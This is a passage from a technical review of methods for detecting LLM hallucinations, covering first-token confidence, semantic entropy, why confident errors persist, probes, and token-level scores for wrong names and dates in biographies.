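First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for agreement in meaning. The averages were 0.875 and 0.839 on PopQA, and 0.764 and 0.748 on TriviaQA. The lead was statistically significant in only three of the six comparisons, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that their score matches agreement in meaning. The result is still useful because first-token confidence requires one generation instead of eleven. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC by only another 0.021 on average, so they seem to detect much of the same uncertainty.

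Grouping by meaning helped much less here than in the *Nature* study. Counting how many of the ten samples matched the greedy answer word for word, after standardising the text, gave an average AUROC of 0.791, almost the same as the 0.793 for agreement in meaning. This is probably because a short answer such as "Portugal" can be worded in fewer ways than a full sentence.

Gabriel and Wang did not compare their score with perplexity or any other score based on the probability of the whole answer, so it is unclear whether the first token is especially informative. They also did not test semantic entropy itself, only the simpler agreement score. They used Qwen2.5-14B to grade the answers and acknowledge that it may be biased when grading the smaller Qwen model.

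First-token confidence can also miss some small errors. "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" begin identically, so a model could give them similar probabilities and still have a first-token confidence near 1. The same applies to two people who share a first name, or two dates in the same month. Semantic entropy and maximum token entropy could both detect that uncertainty. None of these scores helps if the model is confident in the wrong answer throughout, and Gabriel and Wang say they do not expect their score to identify such falsehoods reliably.

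### Combining the mean and the maximum

The Calibrated Entropy Score also uses a single answer, but it uses all of the answer's tokens. If the answer's mean token entropy is higher than 60% of the token entropies in correct text and its maximum is higher than 99% of them, the score is √(0.60 × 0.99) ≈ 0.77.

How much this adds depends on the answer's length. In a one-token answer, the mean and maximum are equal, so the score ranks answers the same way plain token entropy does. In a 50-token answer, the highest of the 50 entropies will typically be around the 98th percentile even if the whole answer is correct. The second factor then barely changes between answers, and the score mostly follows the mean. This may explain why its lead over perplexity is so small.

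Villani and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate shrinks exponentially as answers get longer, but the guarantee is weak for short ones. Suppose the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and the threshold for the mean is 0.5 nats above the average for correct text. For a 50-token answer, their formula guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is below 83%, though the actual rate may be far lower. They also warn that the score loses power on answers of fewer than ten tokens, which include many answers to factual questions.

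In the median of the 80 experiments, the share of tokens above any given entropy threshold differs by at most ten percentage points between correct and wrong answers. The entropy of a single token is therefore a very weak indicator of whether an answer is correct, and any useful signal has to come from combining values across tokens.

Across all the experiments, the Calibrated Entropy Score had an average rank of 6.29 among 17 methods, close to the best average of 6.16. It did not differ significantly from semantic entropy or several other methods that require multiple generations. It won 67% of its pairwise comparisons, but this figure counts wins of any size. For example, it won 79% of comparisons with a version that builds its reference only from answers labelled correct, even though the two never differ by more than 0.002 AUROC on the two models shown in detail. Because the two versions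 perform so similarly, users can build the reference without labelling any answers, but they would still need labels to choose a threshold and measure how many errors the score misses.

### What an AUROC of 0.8 leaves undetected

An AUROC does not determine the miss rate at any particular threshold, but a rough estimate is possible. Assume that the risk scores of correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.80 then means that their centres are 1.19 standard deviations apart, which gives the following rates:

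| Correct answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 87% |
| 5% | 32% | 68% |
| 10% | 46% | 54% |
| 20% | 64% | 36% |

On TriviaQA, the three models Gabriel and Wang tested got about 41% of answers wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate would flag about 190 of the 410 wrong ones and 59 of the 590 correct ones. Of the 751 answers it didn't flag, 220 (29%) would be wrong. If the model were wrong only 5% of the time, the same detector would flag 118 answers, of which 23 would be wrong, and would miss another 27 errors.

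A confidence threshold misses the errors on which the model was most confident, so it is much more likely to miss a confident fabrication than the table suggests. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 90% of errors would also flag 54% of the correct answers.

Real scores may not follow bell curves, so these numbers are only a guide. Gabriel and Wang released their results for each question, so anyone could compute the actual miss rates for their models. They recommend using a low score to trigger a document search or human review, with a threshold calibrated for the subject.

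### Larger and newer models

Most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models. Size alone made little difference in the *Nature* study, where semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But those models date from 2023, and the method did much worse in later tests on other models.

Villani and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.703 on TriviaQA for Llama-3-8B but only 0.555 for GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model. Across all eight datasets, it averaged 0.64 and 0.58. The Calibrated Entropy Score did better, averaging 0.66 and 0.68. Semantic entropy may do worse on GPT-4o-mini because the model tends to repeat the same answer, right or wrong, which leaves little disagreement to measure.

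Differences in method complicate the comparison between the two models. According to the paper's appendix, GPT-4.1-nano judged the open-weight models' answers and GPT-5.4 judged the commercial models' answers. The open-weight models also used greedy decoding for their main answers, while the commercial ones sampled. Llama-3-8B's low scores are hard to compare with the *Nature* results too, because Villani and colleagues put five example questions in each prompt and used a different model to judge entailment.

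There are two further reasons for doubt about current models. Better models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but if training mostly removes the cases where a model guesses, a higher share of the remaining mistakes will be ones it repeats with confidence. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer. The reasoning may already contain the answer when the model begins to write it, in which case the first token's probability will be close to 1 even if the reasoning was unsound. No study discussed here tests either possibility.

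### What changes in Arabic

A threshold chosen for English may not work in another language. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) compared English and Arabic using six open-weight models that handle both. They took their questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, checked the Arabic translation by hand, and kept 772 of the 817 questions. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 91.1% of a sample of 180.

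Token probabilities were systematically lower and more spread out in Arabic, which Alansari and colleagues attribute to the language's complex word forms. A fixed cut-off taken from English would therefore flag too many correct Arabic answers. For most models, correct and wrong answers also overlapped heavily on what Alansari and colleagues call normalised entropy. This measures how evenly the model's top probabilities are spread over the answer, so it is only indirect evidence about token entropy.

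Instead of applying a threshold to one score, Alansari and colleagues trained a small neural network on several features of the model's internal states and token probabilities. They also trained versions that used only the probability features. Averaged over the six models, those versions had the following AUROCs:

| Training language | Tested on English | Tested on Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.645 | 0.573 |
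| Arabic | 0.583 | 0.642 |

Probabilities were about equally informative in English and Arabic when Alansari and colleagues trained and tested the detector in the same language. When they tested it in the other language, it lost nearly half of its advantage over chance, even though they had rescaled the features separately for each language. Adjusting for lower Arabic probabilities is therefore not enough, because the patterns that accompany errors also differ. For ALLaM-7B, a bilingual model developed in Saudi Arabia, the detector trained on English scored 0.450 on Arabic, which is worse than chance. With only 193 test questions, the scores for single models are uncertain by several hundredths, but the average score dropped whether the detector was trained on English or Arabic.

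## Wrong answers given with high certainty

Some wrong answers score as high on decoder confidence as correct ones, so no confidence threshold can separate them. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 try to count these errors, explain where they come from, and detect them by other means.

### Calibration does not remove confident errors

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors, at a known rate. Among 1,000 tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.98, about 20 are wrong. All 1,000 have the same score, so confidence cannot be used to tell the wrong tokens from the right ones.

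Calibration doesn't guarantee a useful detector. A model that gives every answer a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5.

Confident errors also make up a larger share of the total as a calibrated model improves. Take two invented models that answer 1,000 questions each and use only two levels of confidence:

| | Answers at 0.98 | Wrong | Answers at 0.5 | Wrong | Share of errors at 0.98 |
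|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 600 | 12 | 400 | 200 | 6% |
| Stronger model | 950 | 19 | 50 | 25 | 43% |

The stronger model makes far fewer errors, but a threshold between the two levels catches only 57% of them, compared with 94% of the weaker model's errors.

Predicting text also differs from stating facts, because a misconception that many people repeat is a good prediction of what comes next. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites the misconceptions in TruthfulQA as a reminder that a wrong answer need not be a random guess.

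### What the theory of training predicts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a calibrated base model must make errors even if its training data contains none. A base model has learned only to predict text and has not yet been post-trained to answer questions helpfully.

The proof turns the text generator into a classifier. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half random plausible errors. Call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors. If this rule misclassifies a share $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}$ of the mixture, then

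$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model's outputs exceed the probability threshold with how often training text does. Ordinary training on text should keep $\delta$ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

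The bound is easiest to apply to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Let $\mathrm{sr}$ be the share of $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

If 20% of 100 million birthday examples appear once, each person has 364 possible wrong dates, and $\delta$ is zero, the model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version, without questions or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

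These theorems predict that models will make errors, but they don't predict that models will be confident in those errors. A fully calibrated model with no information about a birthday would spread its probability over 365 dates, giving an entropy of 5.9 nats, which any entropy-based detector would catch. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. Their $\delta$ also measures calibration at only one threshold, so a model could be well calibrated there and still be overconfident elsewhere.

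Confident errors therefore need another explanation, and Kalai and colleagues discuss two causes that fit. The first is a model badly suited to the task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The second is false training data, which the model may repeat as readily as true data.

The second half of their argument is about tests. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. With $t = 0.9$, a mistake loses 9 points, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of −7, compared with 0.2 under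 ordinary grading.

A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. The grading discourages *stated* uncertainty. A model can stop writing "I don't know" and still give its guess a low probability, in which case decoder confidence would reveal the uncertainty missing from the wording.

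### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model may assign a high probability to a wrong answer because it learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) exclude those cases in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and look for confident errors on questions the model can answer. An overlapping team, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), repeat the test in *HACK* with a wider range of prompts. Both studies use TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, with Llama, Mistral and Gemma models of 7 to 27 billion parameters.

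*HACK* tests what a model knows by having it answer each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. The model counts as knowing the answer if all six attempts match the reference exactly. The three base models met this standard on about two thirds of TriviaQA and one third of Natural Questions. They gave a mix of correct and incorrect answers on only 3% to 5% of questions.

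*HACK* then asks the known questions again with different introductions. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students, Alice and Bob, are preparing for a test. Others are plain instructions to be accurate. With these introductions, the models got 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of the known Natural Questions. Gemma-2-9B, for example, had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but answered "pentagon" after an instruction to be fully correct and factual.

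*HACK* checks the knowledge test with steering, which shifts the model's activations in the direction that separates correct answers from wrong ones. Steering adds no new facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the right answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the test classed as known and 5% to 7% on those classed as unknown, which supports the test.

To measure certainty, both studies use the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. They then take equal numbers of wrong and correct answers and choose the threshold that misclassifies the fewest:

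$$T^* = \arg\min_t \Big( \#\{\text{wrong answers with certainty} > t\} + \#\{\text{correct answers with certainty} < t\} \Big)$$

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, between 10% and 40% of the errors on known questions were above this threshold. In *HACK*, the range was 9% to 43%.

An ordinary, imperfect detector would produce shares similar to these. If certainty scores for correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 leaves 28% of errors on the wrong side of such a threshold. The shares don't show on their own that confident errors are a separate kind of error.

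The threshold can also be low, as with the Mistral base model, where it was about 0.5. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* gives one example of a high-certainty error from each of six models. The three from base models have first-token probabilities of 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49, while the three from instruction-tuned models have 0.89, 0.98 and 0.99. Most people would call only the instruction-tuned models' errors confident fabrications.

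These errors also recur across prompts, which is better evidence that they aren't just noise. For Mistral-Instruct on TriviaQA, the researchers compared the high-certainty errors from the child prompt with those from the Alice and Bob prompt. Of the questions in either set, 36% were in both. Random error sets of the same size shared 8%. The least certain errors also recurred more often than chance, at 14%, so some of the overlap comes from hard questions. But in every model tested, the most certain errors recurred most.

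The labels in both studies are a weak point because they depend on an exact match with a reference answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns that a mismatch can be a valid answer missing from the reference list. Simhi and colleagues removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors to guard against this, but two of their six published examples still look doubtful. One model answered "Molly Parker" to a question about who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference is June Lockhart, from the original series, but Parker played the role in the 2018 remake. Another model answered "species richness" where the reference was "biodiversity", and species richness is the usual term for the number of species in an area. Labeling mistakes like these probably inflate the count of confident errors especially, because a model is more likely to be confident when its answer is valid.

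*HACK* reports a manual check of 40 randomly chosen errors, in which only one answer was essentially correct. This suggests that few errors overall are mislabelled, but the share could be higher among confident errors. If one error in 40 is mislabelled, all the mislabelled ones are confident, and confident errors are 20% of the total, then one in eight confident errors would be mislabelled.

The studies also leave out most wrong answers. The Mistral base model could answer 15,493 TriviaQA questions correctly. At the error rate of about 5% that *HACK* found with realistic prompts, it would get roughly 770 of them wrong, about 135 with a first-token probability above the threshold. It also failed all six attempts on another 7,650 questions. *HACK* calls the confident errors in that group "uninformed guesses" but doesn't count them, so neither study shows what share of all wrong answers is confident.

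### Errors that survive rephrasing

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, include questions the model can't answer. They took questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions, and tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Whenever a model answered wrongly, they asked again with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings. They then sorted the errors into three groups:

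- **Recoverable errors.** At least one attempt gives the right answer. Kim and colleagues call these "semantic illusions".
- **Expressed uncertainty.** No attempt is right, but the model says at least once that it doesn't know or isn't sure.
- **Persistent errors.** Every attempt gives a wrong answer without any such warning. Kim and colleagues call these "confabulations".

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for wrong answers that vary with the random seed. A different wrong birthday on each attempt fits both this meaning and Kim and colleagues', but the same wrong answer of "G12D" on every attempt fits only Kim and colleagues' meaning.

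The paper also uses "confident" in a special sense, to describe any answer that doesn't express uncertainty in words. A persistent error may still have had a low token probability, so the group contains some errors that decoder confidence could catch and some that it couldn't.

Recoverable errors are a mixed group too. For some of them, the correct answers to paraphrased questions may be lucky guesses rather than knowledge that a better question brought out. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right on each attempt will get at least one of ten right 65% of the time. For half of Gemma's recoverable errors, at most 17% of the paraphrases got a correct answer, and for half of Llama's, at most 13% did.

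Allowing the model to say "I don't know" in one of the instructions changed the proportions sharply:

| | Recoverable | Expressed uncertainty | Persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only instructions | 62% | 2% | 36% |
| One instruction allows "I don't know" | 64% | 32% | 4% |

Most persistent errors therefore concerned questions that the model would answer with "I don't know" if the prompt allowed it. That answer is a warning sign that is easy to obtain and requires no access to probabilities.

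Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven estimate uncertainty, from the wording of the answer, from agreement between samples or from internal activations. These seven gave their highest average risk scores to questions with expressed uncertainty, and missed the following shares of each group:

| | Recoverable | Expressed uncertainty | Persistent |
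|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only instructions | 35.6% | 22.9% | 34.2% |
| One instruction allows "I don't know" | 35.9% | 30.8% | 50.4% |

The miss rate rose from 34.2% to 50.4% because the sorting changed, not because the detectors got worse. The detectors received only the original questions in both cases. The new sorting moved most persistent errors into the middle group and left only those on which the model never expressed doubt. The weighted average of the miss rates, 50.4% on the remaining 4% and 30.8% on the other 32%, is about 33%, which is roughly consistent with the original 34.2%.

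Kim and colleagues count it as a failure when a detector gives a high score to expressed uncertainty, because they don't class such answers as hallucinations. This standard is too strict. A single "I don't know" under any instruction puts a question in the expressed-uncertainty group, but when the models weren't invited to express uncertainty, they did so on only 2% of the questions they got wrong. For most questions in the group, a user who asked normally would have received a plain wrong answer, and a detector that flagged it would have been useful.

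The 50.4% figure is also imprecise. The standard deviation across the seven methods is 33.5 points, so some caught most of the persistent errors and others caught very few. The result shows that uncertainty methods as a group struggle with these errors. It is not a miss rate for decoder confidence, because none of the seven methods is simply mean log-probability or token entropy.

### Where misplaced certainty comes from

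Prompts often include retrieved documents or earlier turns of a conversation, and these can be wrong. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) reports that misleading context often led to confident wrong answers in question answering, while correct context raised both accuracy and confidence.

A model can be expected to give some wrong answers with high certainty because of how it computes probabilities. If the prompt contains a name that fits the question, the model gives that name a high probability whether or not it is correct. Entropy then measures how well the answer fits the prompt. Zhou and colleagues describe a particular risk in systems that reuse their own output as context, where the model can make a guess with low certainty in one step and then rely on it with high certainty in the next.

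**Post-training.** Base models are often well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes the worse calibration to fine-tuning that sharpens the probabilities and human feedback that rewards a confident tone, but proposes this explanation without measuring it.

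A reward for correct answers could produce this effect. Suppose that, given the information the model has, "G12C" is right with a probability of 0.6 and "G12D" with a probability of 0.4. Training on text favours a model that gives the two answers those same probabilities. Sampling from that model would earn an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Always answering "G12C" would earn 0.60, so the reward pushes its probability towards 1, although the answer is still wrong 40% of the time. In practice, developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, which limits this increase.

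Simhi and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning. In the Mistral base model, about 20% of the errors on known questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In Mistral-Instruct, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. A detector that flags only answers below 0.8 would therefore miss many more errors after tuning.

That doesn't prove that confidence became worse at *ranking* answers, since correct answers may have moved up as well. *HACK* gives a better test because it refits the threshold for each model. These are the shares of Mistral's known-question errors above the refitted threshold:

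| Certainty measure | Dataset | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| First-token probability | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | TriviaQA | 18.1% | 21.8% |
| Gap between top two tokens | Natural Questions | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% |

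The share rose on both datasets for semantic entropy. For the two measures based on token probabilities, it rose on TriviaQA and fell on Natural Questions. So tuning clearly shifts the scale, and anyone who reuses an old threshold will miss more errors. How tuning affects what a new threshold can catch depends on the measure and the questions. Using a larger model is not an obvious remedy, because errors from Gemma-2-27B had certainty levels similar to or slightly higher than those from the 9B version.

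Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, can remove errors. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably finds the single D in "DEEPSEEK" by spelling the word out letter by letter. Kim and colleagues mention the risk that a model continues from a flawed step without going back to correct it. Neither study measures how reasoning changes decoder confidence in the errors that remain.

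Confidence may well rise when a model reasons before answering, because the reasoning can settle the answer before the model states it. Suppose six in ten reasoning attempts lead to "G12C" and four in ten to "G12D", and the model gives the answer token a probability of 0.99 at the end of each attempt. The wrong answers then have the same 0.99 probability as the right ones, and the uncertainty lies in which reasoning the model generates. Sampling ten complete attempts and comparing their conclusions would reveal that uncertainty, with a semantic entropy of 0.67 nats, but would require generating all that reasoning ten times.

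### Adding a learned correctness score

The main reply to these findings is that a model's activations may contain information about an answer's correctness that its output probabilities lack. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, using only its activations on the question. They then used a second small classifier to combine the probe's score with an entropy score.

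On TriviaQA, neither signal was always better:

| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Semantic entropy and the probe's score correlated only moderately, with a rank correlation between 0.34 and 0.54, so each contains some information that the other lacks. For example, many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero because all the samples agreed. The probe gave these answers a range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

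When many answers tie at zero entropy, a system that declines risky questions may be unable to keep its error rate below a required limit. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 60 of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that still lets the system answer anything accepts all 500, giving an error rate of 12%, and no other threshold can lower it to 5%.

Phillips and colleagues found such a floor with Ministral on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. None of the entropy scores brought the error rate down to 15% while the system still answered a useful share of the questions. Adding the probe lowered the floor and brought actual error rates closer to their targets. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, the hardest set, where the probe did not reliably help the system meet its target error rate. Combining the probe with the entropy scores also improved the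 average AUROC on all three datasets.

Other studies found similar results. In *HACK*, probes caught more high-certainty errors than sampling or predictive entropy did, and prompts that asked the model to check itself did worst. A probe did even better when high-certainty errors made up 65% of its training errors, though it beat existing methods by only 1 to 5 percentage points. Kim and colleagues found that methods based on activations detected persistent errors better than the other uncertainty methods. Zhou and colleagues also report better detection with a probe that uses token-level uncertainty to choose which activations to read.

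A probe catches some of the errors that entropy misses, but it is unclear how many, because none of the studies reports how many errors above a token probability of, say, 0.9 a probe catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. Probes also need labelled answers for training, and Phillips and colleagues trained their combining classifier on the same examples as the probe, which makes their results slightly optimistic. The probes in *HACK* lost less than five points of accuracy when the prompt style changed, but the questions still came from the same dataset, and the probe in the *Nature* study did worse when the dataset changed.

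What a probe can detect also depends on where it reads the activations. The probe in Phillips and colleagues' study reads them before the model writes anything, so it gives "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" the same score as answers to the same question. It can learn that the model is prone to errors on questions about drug targets, but it can't tell a correct answer from one with a single wrong letter. The probe in *HACK* reads the activations at the last token of the answer, where that difference could in principle show up. But if the model learned the wrong letter from its training data, the activations may look much like those for a true fact.

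## Wrong names and dates in long text

A single risk score is enough for a short answer, but a biography makes dozens of claims, and a reader who learns only that the text is risky still has to check them all. A more useful detector would mark only the errors, such as a wrong birth year. Token probability and token entropy could do this in principle, because the model computes them at every position. Semantic entropy in its basic form cannot, because it compares whole answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey, notes that a whole text is often too coarse a unit for judging correctness, while a single token is too small to carry a meaning.

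### Labelling every word of a biography

In *HalluEntity*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested how well token-level scores find the wrong details in 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5. They started from FActScore, an existing dataset in which each biography is split into short facts that are checked against Wikipedia. One biography calls Lanny Flaherty "an American actor born on December 18, 1949". In FActScore, the nationality is labeled as supported and the date is not, so they count "American" as correct and "December 18, 1949" as wrong.

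GPT-4o divided the text into units and transferred the labels. Yeh and colleagues then checked the whole dataset by hand and changed little. Where the units stayed the same, the labels before and after checking agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94. The reliance on Wikipedia is a greater weakness, because a true fact that it omits can be labeled wrong. Yeh and colleagues corrected some of these cases with a Google search.

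In the dataset, "entity" means any unit, including words like "is" and "in", which nearly always count as correct. The average biography has 120 entities, and 18 of them (15%) are wrong.

### Three ways to use context

Yeh and colleagues compared five scores. Two are the plain $-\log p$ and entropy of each token, averaged over the entity. The other three adjust these values for context.

Relevance weighting comes from Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*. They noticed that much of the uncertainty in an answer belongs to words that hardly matter. In the answer "density of an object", the token "of" had a very high uncertainty, although "density" carries the meaning. Their method deletes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning of the text changes:

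$$R_t = 1 - \mathrm{sim}(y,\; y \setminus y_t), \qquad \mathrm{score}_t = -\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\cdot\frac{R_t}{\sum_k R_k}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity between the text with and without the token. On short questions, this weighting barely raised the AUROC averaged over four chat models and two datasets, from 0.675 for the unweighted sum of $-\log p$ to 0.678. The full method reached 0.724, but it also compares several sampled answers, and that comparison doesn't give a score for a single word.

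Focus, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, passes uncertainty on from earlier tokens. The idea is that a detail is suspect if it depends on another suspect detail. The score is

$$\mathrm{score}_t = k_t\Big(h_t + 0.9\sum_{j<t} a_{tj}\,\mathrm{score}_j\Big)$$

where $k_t$ is 1 for keywords such as names and 0 for everything else, and $a_{tj}$ is the share of the model's attention that token $t$ gives to the earlier token $j$. The token's own uncertainty, $h_t$, is $-\log p$ plus 2 to the power of the entropy in bits. Focus computes both from probabilities that it has adjusted in favour of rare words.

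Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) removes doubt that has nothing to do with facts. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that a model may be undecided about which kind of detail to give next (a graduation year or a field of study), about the wording ("art" or "painting"), or about the fact itself ("painting" or "sculpture"). Only doubt about the fact suggests an error. CCP isolates it in three steps:

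1. **List alternatives.** Take the ten most probable words at that position.
2. **Compare meanings.** Put each alternative in place of the written word, and have an entailment model compare the two versions. If the new version entails the original, the alternative belongs to the set $E$ of equivalent wordings. If it contradicts the original, it belongs to the set $C$ of rival facts. If it does neither, drop it as a different kind of detail.
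3. **Compute the ratio.**

$$\mathrm{CCP}_t = \frac{\sum_{v \in E} p(v)}{\sum_{v \in E \cup C} p(v)}$$

The written word is in $E$, so a ratio of 1 means that the model's candidate words included no rival fact. Yeh and colleagues use $-\log \mathrm{CCP}_t$ as a risk score for a single word.

### One sentence, five scores

Suppose a model writes "She worked as a doctor in Leeds until 1952", and the right year is 1957. The invented probabilities are:

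- "doctor" 0.40, "physician" 0.35, "medic" 0.25
- "Leeds" 0.90, "Hull" 0.10
- "1952" 0.95, "1957" 0.05

The relevance weighting example assumes that "doctor" has 30% of the total relevance and the other two have 20% each. The Focus example ignores the adjustment for rare words and assumes that "Leeds" gives half its attention to "doctor", and that "1952" gives 30% each to "doctor" and "Leeds".

| Score | "doctor" (right) | "Leeds" (right) | "1952" (wrong) |
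|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log p$ | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Relevance weighting | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| CCP | 0 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Focus | 3.86 | 3.23 | 3.18 |

Probability, entropy and relevance weighting all flag the harmless synonym first. CCP clears it completely, because all three words mean the same thing, but ranks the correct city as more suspect than the wrong year. Focus raises the year's score from 1.27 to 3.18 by adding uncertainty passed on from other words. However, it raises the score for "Leeds" almost as much, and most of the added uncertainty is about the synonym.

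CCP would have worked if the model had been unsure of the year. If the model had given three different years probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy at the year would be 1.08 nats, the same as at "doctor", but the CCP score would be 0.92 for the year and 0 for "doctor".

### What the scores flagged

Llama-3-8B computed the scores for these results. The last two columns convert the reported precision and recall, at the threshold that best balances them, into counts for an average biography.

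| Score | AUROC | Wrong entities flagged (of 18) | Correct entities flagged (of 102) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log p$ | 0.57 | 13 | 61 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 15 | 78 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 18 | 102 |
| Relevance weighting | 0.67 | 9 | 26 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 12 | 19 |

Probability and entropy flag well over half of the correct entities, so they don't help a reader find the mistake. Relevance weighting and Focus raise far fewer false alarms, but even with Focus, most flags fall on correct entities. The thresholds also come from the test data, so a threshold chosen in advance would probably do worse.

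The pattern held for all 17 models, which range from 2.7 billion to well over 100 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Mistral, Yi, InternLM2, Aquila2 and Phi families. An earlier version of the paper, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025), lists every result. AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 for $-\log p$ and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Focus. Larger models rarely had much better results, and the smallest, Phi-2, had the best results for both probability and entropy.

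No score had an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above about 0.2 on the 54 biographies where fewer than 10% of entities were wrong. These biographies come closest to a correct passage with a single error. F1 is low partly because errors are rare, since flagging every entity gives an F1 of 0.26 when 15% of entities are wrong and 0.10 when 5% are.

Part of Focus's lead may come from its keyword filter rather than its uncertainty estimates. Nouns, names and numbers make up 40% of the words in the dataset and are wrong about a third of the time. The published error rates imply that roughly 22% of all words are wrong, so a rule that flags every noun, name and number would flag about 60% of the wrong words and 35% of the correct ones. That gives an AUROC of about 0.62 without using any probabilities. This figure is for words rather than entities, so the comparison with 0.57 is loose,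 but Focus's keyword filter applies much of the same rule. The filter should matter less when scoring whole outputs, and it seems to. In one comparison across twelve tasks in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025), Focus averaged 0.392 and perplexity 0.385.

Systems that check the text itself do little better than Focus by AUROC on this dataset. *Enoki* (2026) reports 0.776 for GPT-5.2 when prompted to find the errors, about the same as Focus, and 0.797 for its own best system, which extracts statements from the text and verifies them. The difference is clearer in AUPRC, which averages precision over all levels of recall and is 0.15 for random guessing here. Enoki's system scored 0.55, Focus 0.40 and GPT-5.2 0.37.

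### Why CCP did well elsewhere

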